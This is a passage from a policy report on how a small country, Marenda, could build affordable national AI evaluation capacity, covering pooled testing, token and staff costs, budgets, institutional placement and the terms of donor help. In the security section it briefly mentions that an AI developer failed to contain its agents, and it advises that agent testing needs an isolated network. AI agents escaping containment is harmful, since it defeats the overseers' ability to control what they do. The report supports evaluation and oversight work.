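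Sharing staff is cheaper and can begin with an exchange of letters. Reading foreign reports is a good first job for such a group, because much of the information about a model is relevant to every member. One country could take notes on each new system card, another could check them, and all of them could use the notes. But the arrangement depends on busy people working for other governments, and their own ministers will call them back when they are needed at home.

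Joint purchasing gives small states the most influence over a vendor. A company might refuse Marenda's request for a test account and the right to publish results, but find it harder to refuse the same request from five governments. The Pan American Health Organization has bought vaccines for countries in the Americas this way since the late 1970s. Buying a chatbot together is harder than buying vaccines, because each country has its own benefit rules and perhaps its own language.

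Marenda's test plan shows how much work five countries could save. The neighbours could probably adapt 300 of its 700 test cases (the 150 on health, the 50 on private data and the 100 on misuse). The other 400 depend on Marenda's benefit rules and local offices, so each country would have to write its own.

cases written separately = 5 × 700 = 3,500

cases written together = 300 + (5 × 400) = 2,300

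The countries would write about a third fewer cases. They would still have to translate the shared ones, and each would have to mark all 700 answers in its own language, so total staff time would fall by less than a third.

Pooling results can also mislead. Suppose each of the five countries tests the chatbot on 50 different urgent fever cases, and it sends every child to a clinic. The 250 correct answers together would put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 1.2%, compared with 5.8% for one country's 50. But the lower figure applies only to the average across the five languages. The chatbot could be nearly perfect in four of them and miss one urgent case in 20 in Marendan, and it would not be very surprising if it still got all 50 Marendan cases right. Each health ministry should therefore use the limit for its own language.

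Marenda should probably begin with joint purchasing, because it already has a product to buy and its neighbours may want something similar. Its ministry could propose terms like these:

> Each country chooses its own test questions, and we agree on the shared ones by majority vote. Each pays its own markers, and we split the cost of translation equally. The vendor must give every country a test account. If the product fails a shared test on privacy or urgent health advice, none of us pays for that function until the vendor has fixed it. Each country decides for itself whether to launch. Any of us may publish our results. Any of us may also leave with three months' notice and take a copy of all the tests.

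Under the payment rule, the vendor cannot ignore a serious fault and sell to whichever country is in the biggest hurry. The exit rule matters most to the smallest members, who could otherwise lose the tests they helped write if a larger neighbour took over the scheme.

If the first purchase goes well, the same officials could start sharing the work of reading foreign reports. A hub would make sense only once members have enough testing to keep a permanent team busy and have agreed who will pay for the hub after the first grant runs out.

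## What a minimal national evaluation function costs

A team that reads foreign evaluations and tests a few public services could cost Marenda a few hundred thousand dollars a year, most of it in wages. The published budgets of AI institutes are a poor guide to this cost because those institutes mostly do work that Marenda can leave to them.

### What existing institutes spend

| Body | Money | What it pays for |
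|---|---|---|
| Britain's AI Security Institute | £66 million a year (about $89 million) as of 2026 | More than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams. Priority access to public supercomputers is extra |
| The US centre | $10 million in fiscal 2026, plus about $5 million a year from a loan | Evaluations and standards, with less than a third of the British institute's staff |
| Canada's institute | C$50 million over five years, announced in 2024 | The launch and first years |
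| Australia's institute | A$29.9 million, announced in 2025 | Setting up the institute |
| The EU's AI Office | €9.08 million for one set of outside testing contracts | Specialist tests of the most capable models. Wages for the office's own staff of more than 140 are extra |

The British figure comes from the AI Security Institute's website, converted at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. By the spring of 2026 the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to DSIT, the science ministry it belongs to. Its budget is growing. Out-Law News reported a pledge of £240 million in the 2025 spending review, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million without specifying the period it covers.

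The American centre had received $10 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Estimates of what it needs vary widely. NIST requested $28 million for the centre for fiscal 2027. A bill in the House of Representatives would provide $20 million a year, but its sponsor thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants the centre to grow, estimates that a limited version would cost $26 million and a fully equipped one $84 million. These figures cover different work. Even IFP's limited centre would study foreign competitors and represent American interests in standards bodies, and Marenda needs neither.

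Galdon Clavell and Magaard write, without citing a source, that the new institutes have an average budget of $10 million and a few dozen staff. At that average, the network's ten members would spend $100 million in total. Britain and the United States alone spend about $99 million, or $104 million with the loan, and Canada's share adds roughly $7 million a year. The average therefore can't be right if it includes Britain. The $10 million figure may still fairly describe a typical institute, since the American and Canadian budgets are both fairly close to it.

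The staff numbers are plausible too. IFP assumes that each post costs $350,000 a year, including benefits and facilities. It adds 10% for other overheads, then 10% of the new total for contractors and 8% for computing:

cost per post = $350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18 = about $454,000

At that rate, $10 million pays for 22 people and $15 million for 33. The same money would pay for many more people in a country with lower wages.

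### Staff, speakers and the smaller bills

Wages are the largest cost because much of the work is reading. IFP says evaluators may have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to tell whether it solved a problem properly or failed because the question was faulty. Building a test also takes more engineers than running it. IFP expects finished tests to last for many years, which seems optimistic because OpenAI is already retiring some of its own. Marenda's questions about the child allowance would need rewriting whenever the benefit rules changed.

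Small teams can save money on administrators and software. IFP assumes one support post for every six to ten technical ones, so a team of four needs no separate administrator. The British institute's Inspect program and Singapore's Moonshot are both free.

Pay for native speakers is the cost that officials are most likely to leave out. Adan and colleagues note that relying on volunteers limited how much the South African team behind SAfriSenti could do. Volunteers also can't easily make themselves available at short notice when a vendor changes its model. A ministry should pay its markers by the hour, and if it borrows nurses or clerks, it should pay for someone to cover their usual work.

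Computing power can cost very little. Sunbird AI's study of how much recorded speech a system needs to learn Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu took about 20 hours of chip time, or $60 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour. The fetal-ultrasound study needed only a consumer graphics card. But a single study is easier to pay for than a permanent service. Adan and colleagues examined five African benchmarking projects, and none had documented access to computing power beyond the current project. They also cite a United Nations estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI specialists, including people who build models as well as those who test them, have the computing resources they need.

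Security costs depend on what the team keeps and runs. A team that only reads reports needs little more than encrypted storage and a record of who opened each confidential file. A team that tests agents needs an isolated network and someone who can maintain it, since even OpenAI failed to contain its agents. A small institute without such a network shouldn't test capable agents.

The function needs lawyers and procurement officers to write the vendor's duties into the contract, check confidentiality agreements with foreign institutes, and make sure that test files sent abroad don't contain claimants' details. Hiring them costs little compared with the problems they prevent.

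### Question tests and agent tests

AI companies charge for models by the token, with one price for the text a customer sends (input) and a higher one for the text the model writes (output). Suppose a team has 5,000 prompts in each of three languages and runs each prompt three times. The average prompt is 500 tokens and the average answer is 800. The assumed prices are $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens.

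answers = 5,000 × 3 × 3 = 45,000

input = 45,000 × 500 = 22.5 million tokens, costing $90

output = 45,000 × 800 = 36 million tokens, costing $720

total = $810

Prices vary between models and change often, so an official should put the provider's current prices into the same sum. Several things can make the real bill larger:

- Providers usually charge for a model's hidden reasoning as output. If each answer takes another 5,000 tokens of reasoning, the bill rises by $4,500.
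- The same sentence often takes more tokens in a low-resource language. If one of the three languages needs three times as many, the $810 becomes $1,350.
- An automated judge that reads each prompt and answer and writes 200 tokens adds about $410 at the same prices.
- The bill is in dollars. If the local currency loses a fifth of its value, the local cost rises by a quarter.

Human readers would cost far more than all of this. At three minutes an answer, one person would need 2,250 hours to read all 45,000, more than a year of full-time work. Two readers who each read every answer at $15 an hour would cost $67,500, about 83 times the basic charge for the model. If they read a random tenth of the answers and left the rest to an automated judge, the readers would cost $6,750.

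Agent tests are much more expensive because an agent may read and write for hours on a single task. FrontierMath Erdős, a mathematics benchmark, has a cap of $300 per problem, so $810 wouldn't cover three problems at the cap. In the British institute's simulated attacks, each attempt could use 100 million tokens. At the prices above, that is $400 to $2,000 per attempt, depending on how many of the tokens are output, or $4,000 to $20,000 for ten attempts. Discounts for text that a model rereads can reduce this. The cybersecurity tests in the network's July 2025 exercise allowed about 3 billion tokens per model, which would cost $12,000 to $60,000 at the same prices.

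These costs have probably been rising, because testers now let models work for longer. The British institute's limit per attempt was forty times the one in the July 2025 exercise, though the tasks differed. In July 2026 the institute warned that cheap tests can understate a model's abilities and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

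A poor country should take this warning seriously before it buys its own cyber tests. If Marenda spent $5,000 testing a model and the model failed to break into anything, that might only mean that the money ran out. The ministry could learn more from a free foreign report on a test with a large budget.

### Three budgets

The budgets below illustrate costs for a country like Marenda, and an official should replace the assumptions with local figures. They assume that an ordinary professional earns $30,000 a year and an engineer who can run models earns $60,000. Multiplying these salaries by 1.8, as IFP does for American staff, gives full costs of $54,000 and $108,000. The budgets also assume that native speakers and borrowed professionals cost $15 an hour, that nobody donates money or model credits, and that no neighbouring country shares the work.

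The first budget pays for a reading desk of four ordinary professionals. The desk could instead have three or five people, which would lower or raise the total by $54,000. The second budget adds two engineers and two test coordinators to test six applications a year, each in two languages. The third pays for an institute of 24 people, half of them engineers.

| Yearly cost | Reading desk | Desk plus application testing | Small institute |
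|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | $216,000 | $540,000 | $1,944,000 |
| Native speakers and borrowed professionals | – | $54,000 | $108,000 |
| Model use | $2,000 | $10,000 | $300,000 |
| Rented computing | – | $3,000 | $48,000 |
| Security | $5,000 | $30,000 | $250,000 |
| Outside legal and procurement help | $10,000 | $30,000 | $100,000 |
| Translation, specialists, training and travel | $27,000 | $80,000 | $300,000 |
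| **Total** | **$260,000** | **$747,000** | **$3,050,000** |

In the second budget, each application needs about 300 hours from native speakers in each language. They would spend about 170 of those hours marking 700 answers in a first test, 300 in a retest and 60 more every month, with two people reading each answer. They would spend the rest writing questions and settling disagreements. The basic model charges for all twelve sets of tests are less than $400 a year, so the $10,000 leaves room for hidden reasoning, automated judges and repeat runs.

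The third budget allows up to $60,000 per model for agent tests on four models, and another $60,000 for all other model use. It also includes 16,000 hours on rented chips, enough to run eight chips for 2,000 hours each. Model use and computing come to about 11% of the total, compared with about 7% in IFP's American budget, because wages are lower in Marenda but computing prices aren't. Engineers' pay is the least certain assumption, and doubling it would raise the institute's total to about $4.3 million.

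| | Decisions it supports | What still depends on others |
|---|---|---|
| Reading desk | When to warn hospitals and other operators; which vendor claims to reject; what to put in a contract; whether an incident abroad affects the country | Every test result. Developers and foreign institutes supply the evidence, and other ministries lend people for local checks |
| Desk plus application testing | Whether to launch, limit or suspend a public service; whether a new version has got worse; whether a product works in the local language | Foreign institutes for dangerous capabilities; developers for facts about models and safeguards |
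| Small institute | Which open-weight model the government should use; whether some foreign findings hold up; what to ask for in joint tests | Developers for access before release and for the workings of closed models; richer institutes for biological tests and the most expensive cyber tests |

For Marenda's four million people, the reading desk costs between six and seven cents per person a year, the second option about 19 cents and the institute about 76 cents. Brazil's national AI plan commits about $4.25 billion through 2028, and less than half of 1% of it goes to oversight and governance, according to Galdon Clavell and Magaard. That is at most about $21 million for a country of more than 200 million people. Setting aside 2% of a $13 million AI programme could pay for the reading desk.

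Marenda should start with the desk. Marenda already pays three technical staff, so if the digital ministry can free them from their other work, the desk needs only one new post and about $44,000 for other costs. Marenda can also borrow clerks and nurses to test the benefits chatbot. Their 300 hours would cost $4,500, which is a good reason not to hire a testing team for a single product.

The second budget makes sense when several ministries are buying AI products. It costs $487,000 more than the desk, or about $81,000 for each of six applications. That would be reasonable for a system that helps decide who gets a disability payment, but wasteful for a tool that drafts memos. If there are fewer than three or four important applications a year, the ministry would probably do better to hire an outside firm for each one.

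Most countries of Marenda's size shouldn't build the small institute. Much of its $3 million would pay for weaker versions of tests that richer institutes already run, and the institute would still have no right to see a model before release. It could be worth the money in a country that develops its own models, has tens of millions of people speaking a language that foreign testers ignore, or can serve as a hub for its neighbours.

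### Paying people enough to stay

Even rich governments struggle to hire evaluators because AI companies pay more. At a House hearing, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, suggested "tours of duty", in which specialists join the government for a limited time. IFP budgets for a salary of $195,200, and more for senior researchers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the British institute has attracted leading specialists while paying less than companies do. However, it can offer them early access to the newest models, which Marenda can't.

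The state could offer staff interesting work, permission to publish, a permanent post, and a say in whether a service reaches the public. Temporary or part-time appointments can work for engineers, such as a university lecturer who might spend two days a week on the team. These appointments suit a reading desk less well, because much of its value comes from staff remembering what last year's vendor promised and which reports turned out to be wrong.

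A four-person desk loses an eighth of its year's work if one person leaves and it takes three months to fill the post and three more to train the replacement. Raising all four salaries by 10% would cost $12,000, a little under 5% of the desk's budget, and would probably be worth it if it prevented one departure every two years. The ministry should also make sure that two people can do each task. It should avoid hiring anyone who expects to join the vendor soon, and it can require evaluators to wait a few months before joining a company whose product they have tested.

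### Where to put the team

A team needs enough influence for ministers to act on its findings and enough independence to publish bad news. The American centre has had trouble with both. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes a small group of highly respected specialists whose tests seem to have had little influence on the government's decision to restrict Mythos and Fable. In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new head after four days, and in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence.

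Transformer judges the British institute more influential. The institute works with the national cyber-security agency, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. Those links depend partly on who holds the jobs, so they may not survive a change of government.

Marenda could place its team in one of several institutions. The digital ministry knows the products best, but it also buys them, and officials are often reluctant to tell their own minister to delay a launch. A cyber-security agency would handle the hospital warnings well but might keep too much secret and take little interest in child allowances. The national audit office is used to publishing criticism, but it usually examines projects after the government has spent the money. A standards bureau or data protection authority may be the best compromise if it has competent managers and doesn't sell certificates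 to the vendors whose products the team evaluates.

For a reading desk, the digital ministry is good enough, because the staff need to see contracts before anyone signs them. Once the team starts testing products, it should move to a body that doesn't buy them. Wherever it sits, a few written rules would protect it better than a friendly minister:

The evaluation team publishes its advice before a public service opens, leaving out only personal data, confidential material and working attack methods. A ministry that rejects the advice publishes its reasons. The team's budget runs for three years at a time. The government may dismiss the team's head only for misconduct or failure to do the job, and must explain the decision to parliament.

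## Terms on which outside help builds lasting capacity

Marenda may not have to pay for all of this itself. AI developers give researchers free use of their models, cloud companies give away computing time, and foundations, development agencies and richer institutes offer money, training and tools. But most of this help stops within a few years, and a ministry that depends on it can end up with a testing programme it can't afford.

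### What is on offer, and when it ends

| Help | What it supplies | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' research credits | Free use of one company's models | After a year, or when the project finishes |
| Cloud grants | Computing time, for example to run open-weight models | When the credit runs out or expires |
| Open testing tools | Software for running and scoring tests | Never, though somebody has to keep the software up to date |
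| Secondments | An experienced tester who works alongside local staff | When the expert goes home |
| Training by richer institutes and charities | Courses, often only a few days long | When the course ends. The skills last as long as the staff stay |
| Philanthropic and development money | Wages, native speakers, test questions, audits | At the end of the grant |
| UN schemes | Scientific reports, a forum and possibly money | Depends on the scheme |

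Open tools are the safest help to accept because a team can keep its copy. Dias recommends Inspect, Moonshot and the OECD's catalogue of free tests and measures. Dias wrote for Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together AI companies, researchers and civil society groups.

AI Safety Asia, a charity, ran a two-day course for some Indonesian officials and a four-day course for those who carry out AI policy. Four days is enough to learn what to ask a vendor, but not how to run a trial with 700 test cases. Seconding an expert to a ministry would probably teach officials more, because the expert would work on the ministry's own products. Dias recommends secondments but gives no example of one in AI testing.

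Plenty of funding is available, but little of it pays for testing. Galdon Clavell and Magaard estimate dedicated funding for AI in development at $350–600 million a year, mostly from about a dozen institutions. Among newer funds, Current AI started in 2025 with $400 million, and Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations, has pledged $500 million over five years. Their grants have so far gone to work such as policy research, advocacy and journalism.

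Some gifts create new dependence. In May 2026 Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced a $200 million partnership that offers grants, free use of Anthropic's models and technical help to health, education and economic programmes in poorer countries. Galdon Clavell and Magaard welcome the money but worry that many public services will run on one company's model, with quality judged by that company's own benchmarks. A ministry that joins such a scheme should find out what the service will cost when the free use ends.

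The UN has so far offered more discussion than money. According to Cai and Guan, the General Assembly passed a resolution on building AI capacity in July 2024 and agreed in August 2025 to create the scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN has also planned a Global Fund for AI, which would pool contributions so that every country has a minimum level of skills, computing power, data and models. In February 2026 Dias described the fund as being launched. In July, Cai and Guan were still calling for a new financing window run by the World Bank, regional development banks, UN agencies and better-off Southern countries, which suggests that the fund was not yet meeting the need. Marenda shouldn't budget for UN money until it sees an amount and an application date.

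Cai and Guan want their window to pay for a computing centre in each region with at least 10,000 high-end chips. Renting 10,000 chips for a year at $3 per chip-hour would cost about $263 million, roughly a thousand times the budget of Marenda's reading desk, though the centre would presumably also serve people who build models. Cai and Guan also propose training three to five certified technical regulators in each of the least developed countries within three years. This would cost far less and help a ministry like Marenda's much more.

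### What the credit programmes promise

Adan and colleagues collected the published terms, as of December 2025, of the programmes that African evaluation projects had used. None of the programmes renewed automatically. The table follows their record, and the OpenAI row also draws on the company's own pages.

| Provider | Length | Renewal | Rules on publishing results |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | One year | New application, at OpenAI's discretion | In a separate policy |
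| Anthropic | One project | New application | None found |
| Google | One credit cycle | New competition | None found |
| Microsoft | Length of the credit agreement | New application | None found |
| Oracle | One project | New application | None found |
| Cohere For AI, the research arm of an AI company | One grant cycle | New competition | None found |
| Lacuna Fund, which pays for datasets | One grant cycle | New competition | Data and results must be public |
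| Hewlett Foundation | One grant cycle, sometimes several years | Not automatic | Generally free to publish academic work |

Adan and colleagues conclude that none of the commercial programmes publishes its rules on what researchers may publish. OpenAI seems to be an exception, because it asks applicants to read a "sharing & publication policy" before they apply. A team using any of the other programmes should get written permission to publish.

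OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program* offers up to $1,000 in credits. The credits expire after a year, and OpenAI won't extend or renew them. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, a team that wants more can apply again and describe its progress. OpenAI reviews applications every three months and takes another four to six weeks to issue credits after a decision. A team that just misses a review could therefore wait more than four months, and the model it meant to test might have a successor by then.

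At the prices assumed earlier, $1,000 would pay for one round of the question tests, which costs $810, or at most two attempts at a long simulated cyberattack. It would cover only a small part of a broad comparison of models. HELM, a set of tests from Stanford University, covered 30 models, and Dias reports that access to the closed ones alone cost $38,001.

The provider can also limit which topics its help covers. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) describes free credits for work on AI safety and alignment topics "that we consider high priority", so a test of child-allowance advice in Marendan might not qualify.

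Other conditions may be in the small print. Under the rules of a separate programme for scientists, Anthropic can use team members' names and photographs in advertising worldwide, permanently and without payment. A government evaluator should never agree to that, because its findings about Anthropic would be hard to trust if its staff appeared in the company's advertisements.

OpenAI now offers academics free use of ChatGPT, with training and support, according to R&D World's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*. Marenda's university partners could learn a lot from using it, but to test the benefits chatbot they would still need a test account from its vendor.

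### Does free access change what people test?

A company that provides free access to its models can withdraw it. OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024), written for safety researchers testing unreleased models, let the company read their prompts and interrupt or cancel the service. Adan and colleagues cite Meredith Whittaker's argument that researchers who depend on the industry's resources feel pressure to avoid findings that could make them lose those resources, even when nobody censors them.

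The argument is plausible but hard to test, because a team that drops an awkward question leaves no record of it. Adan and colleagues report no case of an African team losing access because of what it found.

Deadlines probably affect which tests a team chooses more than fear does. A team with one year of credits will tend to build a benchmark that it can finish and publish, rather than start monthly checks that it may have to abandon. OpenAI holds safety researchers to its ordinary usage policies, so a team that plans to test refusals should first ask whether this could get its account suspended.

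Short-term credits have helped African researchers build and run AI tests, and it would have been a mistake to refuse them and wait for a permanent laboratory. AfroBench combined 22 datasets and includes a smaller version that others can run cheaply. IrokoBench, which had people translate three tests into 17 African languages, relied on five separate short-term sources of support. Uhura tested OpenAI's models partly with credits from OpenAI and was still published independently.

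Researchers can sometimes critique an AI evaluation without credits for models or computing power. A Kenyan team used only public documents to examine HealthBench, an OpenAI medical test. The team argued that the test relied too much on expert opinion and neglected tropical diseases, and it proposed an alternative based on clinical guidelines. But it hasn't run the alternative, which would require access to models, computing power and money.

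Short-term credits are therefore good for making materials that last, such as test questions, translations and marked answers, but poor for monitoring a product over several years. Marenda should use free credits to make those materials and pay for its monthly chatbot tests itself, since the model charges for the tests are small.

### Control, demand or a whole system

Adan and colleagues think the main obstacle is lack of control, so they want multi-year funding, dedicated computing power, local authority over priorities and renewable access from developers. All twelve projects they studied had time-limited resources, and none documented having all three of a permanent team, its own computing power and a multi-year mandate. This is good evidence that the work is fragile, but weaker evidence that the remedy would work, because no project in the sample had tried it.

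Galdon Clavell and Magaard, writing for the Eticas Foundation, argue that few people learn to evaluate AI systems because nobody has to evaluate the ones already in use, so few people pay for evaluations. They want funders to make independent evaluation a condition of funding, include its cost in each project's budget and guarantee publication. If funders spent 2% of their $350–600 million a year this way, that would be $7–12 million, enough for 27 to 46 reading desks like Marenda's.

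Their evidence comes mostly from their own audits, and Eticas has a stake in the advice. But one of Dias's interviewees independently said that in poorer countries, it is mainly companies with international clients that assess their AI, because of rules such as the EU AI Act. One would expect this if demand were the problem.

A requirement does little unless someone enforces it. New York City required employers to publish bias audits of hiring software, but fewer than 5% of the employers covered did so. By contrast, Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that compliance with rules on free public access to research passed 80% once funders made grant payments depend on it. Funders of AI projects could likewise hold back a payment until the evaluation is public.

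Dias identifies the obstacle as the lack of a whole system and proposes that a country assess its own AI risks, choose suitable tools, train people, set criteria and cooperate with others. The proposal rests on desk research, consultations and interviews with 20 practitioners in Africa, Asia and Latin America. Interviews are a good way to find obstacles, but they can't show which one matters most or whether removing it would help. Dias also consulted Galdon Clavell and uses Eticas's work as an example, so agreement between the two proposals is weaker evidence than it seems.

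The proposals conflict over funding. If each funder pays for an evaluation of each project, this could produce a series of short contracts, which Adan and colleagues consider a poor way to build permanent capacity. The funder might also choose the questions, and control would then pass from the developer to the funder rather than to the country. A funder in a hurry will be tempted to hire an experienced European firm, even though Galdon Clavell and Magaard insist that the capacity belongs in the regions where the systems run. A better contract would put a local team in charge and pay the foreign firm to check the team's work.

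Even long-running help from one donor can fail. Galdon Clavell and Magaard want a lasting record of how AI systems affect people, modelled on the Demographic and Health Surveys. American aid had funded those surveys in about 90 countries since 1984, but cuts to that aid halted the programme in early 2025.

They also disagree about computing power. Many of Dias's interviewees called it a major obstacle, and Dias estimates that evaluating a medium or large model takes at least four to eight high-end chips. But the estimate refers to MLPerf, which measures how fast hardware runs AI, so it is a poor guide to how much computing power it takes to test a chatbot's advice. A ministry that tests through a vendor's account needs no such chips of its own.

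Where direct testing is too difficult, Dias suggests starting with companies' procedures, for instance by checking them against ISO/IEC 42001, an international management standard. Galdon Clavell and Magaard call that a low bar, because the standard covers a company's paperwork and processes, not how its product behaves. They are right about Marenda's case, because a well-run vendor can still sell a chatbot that gives families wrong information about the child allowance. Clerks can find such errors in a few days.

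Marenda should begin with demand, because it can create some without anyone's permission by writing a pre-launch test into its purchase contract. Control becomes the main concern once outsiders offer help. Dias's five parts are useful later as a list of what might still be missing.

### The first three years

In year one, Marenda should ask for help that builds lasting capacity. The best requests are a six-month secondment, training for at least two people on each task, and a grant to pay native speakers to write and mark Marendan questions. The seconded expert should work beside a named member of staff and leave written instructions. Cai and Guan likewise put purchasing rules, basic data protection and staff training before model evaluation.

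Marenda should also agree with any donor from the start how the donor's share will fall. The desk needs about $98,000 a year in new money, for one post and other costs. A donor could pay $75,000 in the first year, $50,000 in the second and $25,000 in the third. Marenda's share would rise from $23,000 to $48,000 and then $73,000, and it would pay the full amount from year four.

In year two, the team retests the chatbot when its model changes, and the foreign expert only reviews the results. The team also shares suitable test questions with neighbouring countries. By then, the finance ministry should require every foreign-funded AI project to set aside money for an independent test.

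In year three, the team should carry out one full evaluation without foreign staff or free credits. This directly tests whether it meets Cai and Guan's standard for real capacity, which is that recipients can run and improve the work alone after the cooperation ends. If the team can't complete the evaluation, Marenda can negotiate more time for the part that failed or cut the programme back to what it can keep running.

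| Term | Year one | Year two | Year three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Twelve months, so that staff can test, wait for repairs and test again | Two years, to cover several versions of a model | Up to three more years, only for work that Marenda can't yet do or pay for |
| Renewal | The helper decides three months before the end | Automatic, unless either side gives six months' notice and reasons | As in year two, with a second source of help ready |
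| Publication | Marenda may publish without approval. The helper gets ten working days to point out security risks | The helper also promises not to end access because of an unfavourable finding | As in year two, and both sides publish the agreement itself |
| Choice of targets | The helper may suggest products to test, but Marenda decides | Marenda may test the helper's own models and its competitors' | Marenda sets a yearly plan, and the helper gets no vote |
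| Ownership of test data | Marenda owns the questions, answers and scores. Nobody may train a model on them | Marenda may share them with its neighbours | The helper hands over everything it still holds, in a form that other software can read |

A developer may refuse some of these terms for a small grant because its programme probably has one set of rules for everyone. Marenda should compromise on length before publication or ownership. If a company insists on approving the results, the ministry can turn down the credits and pay the $810 itself.
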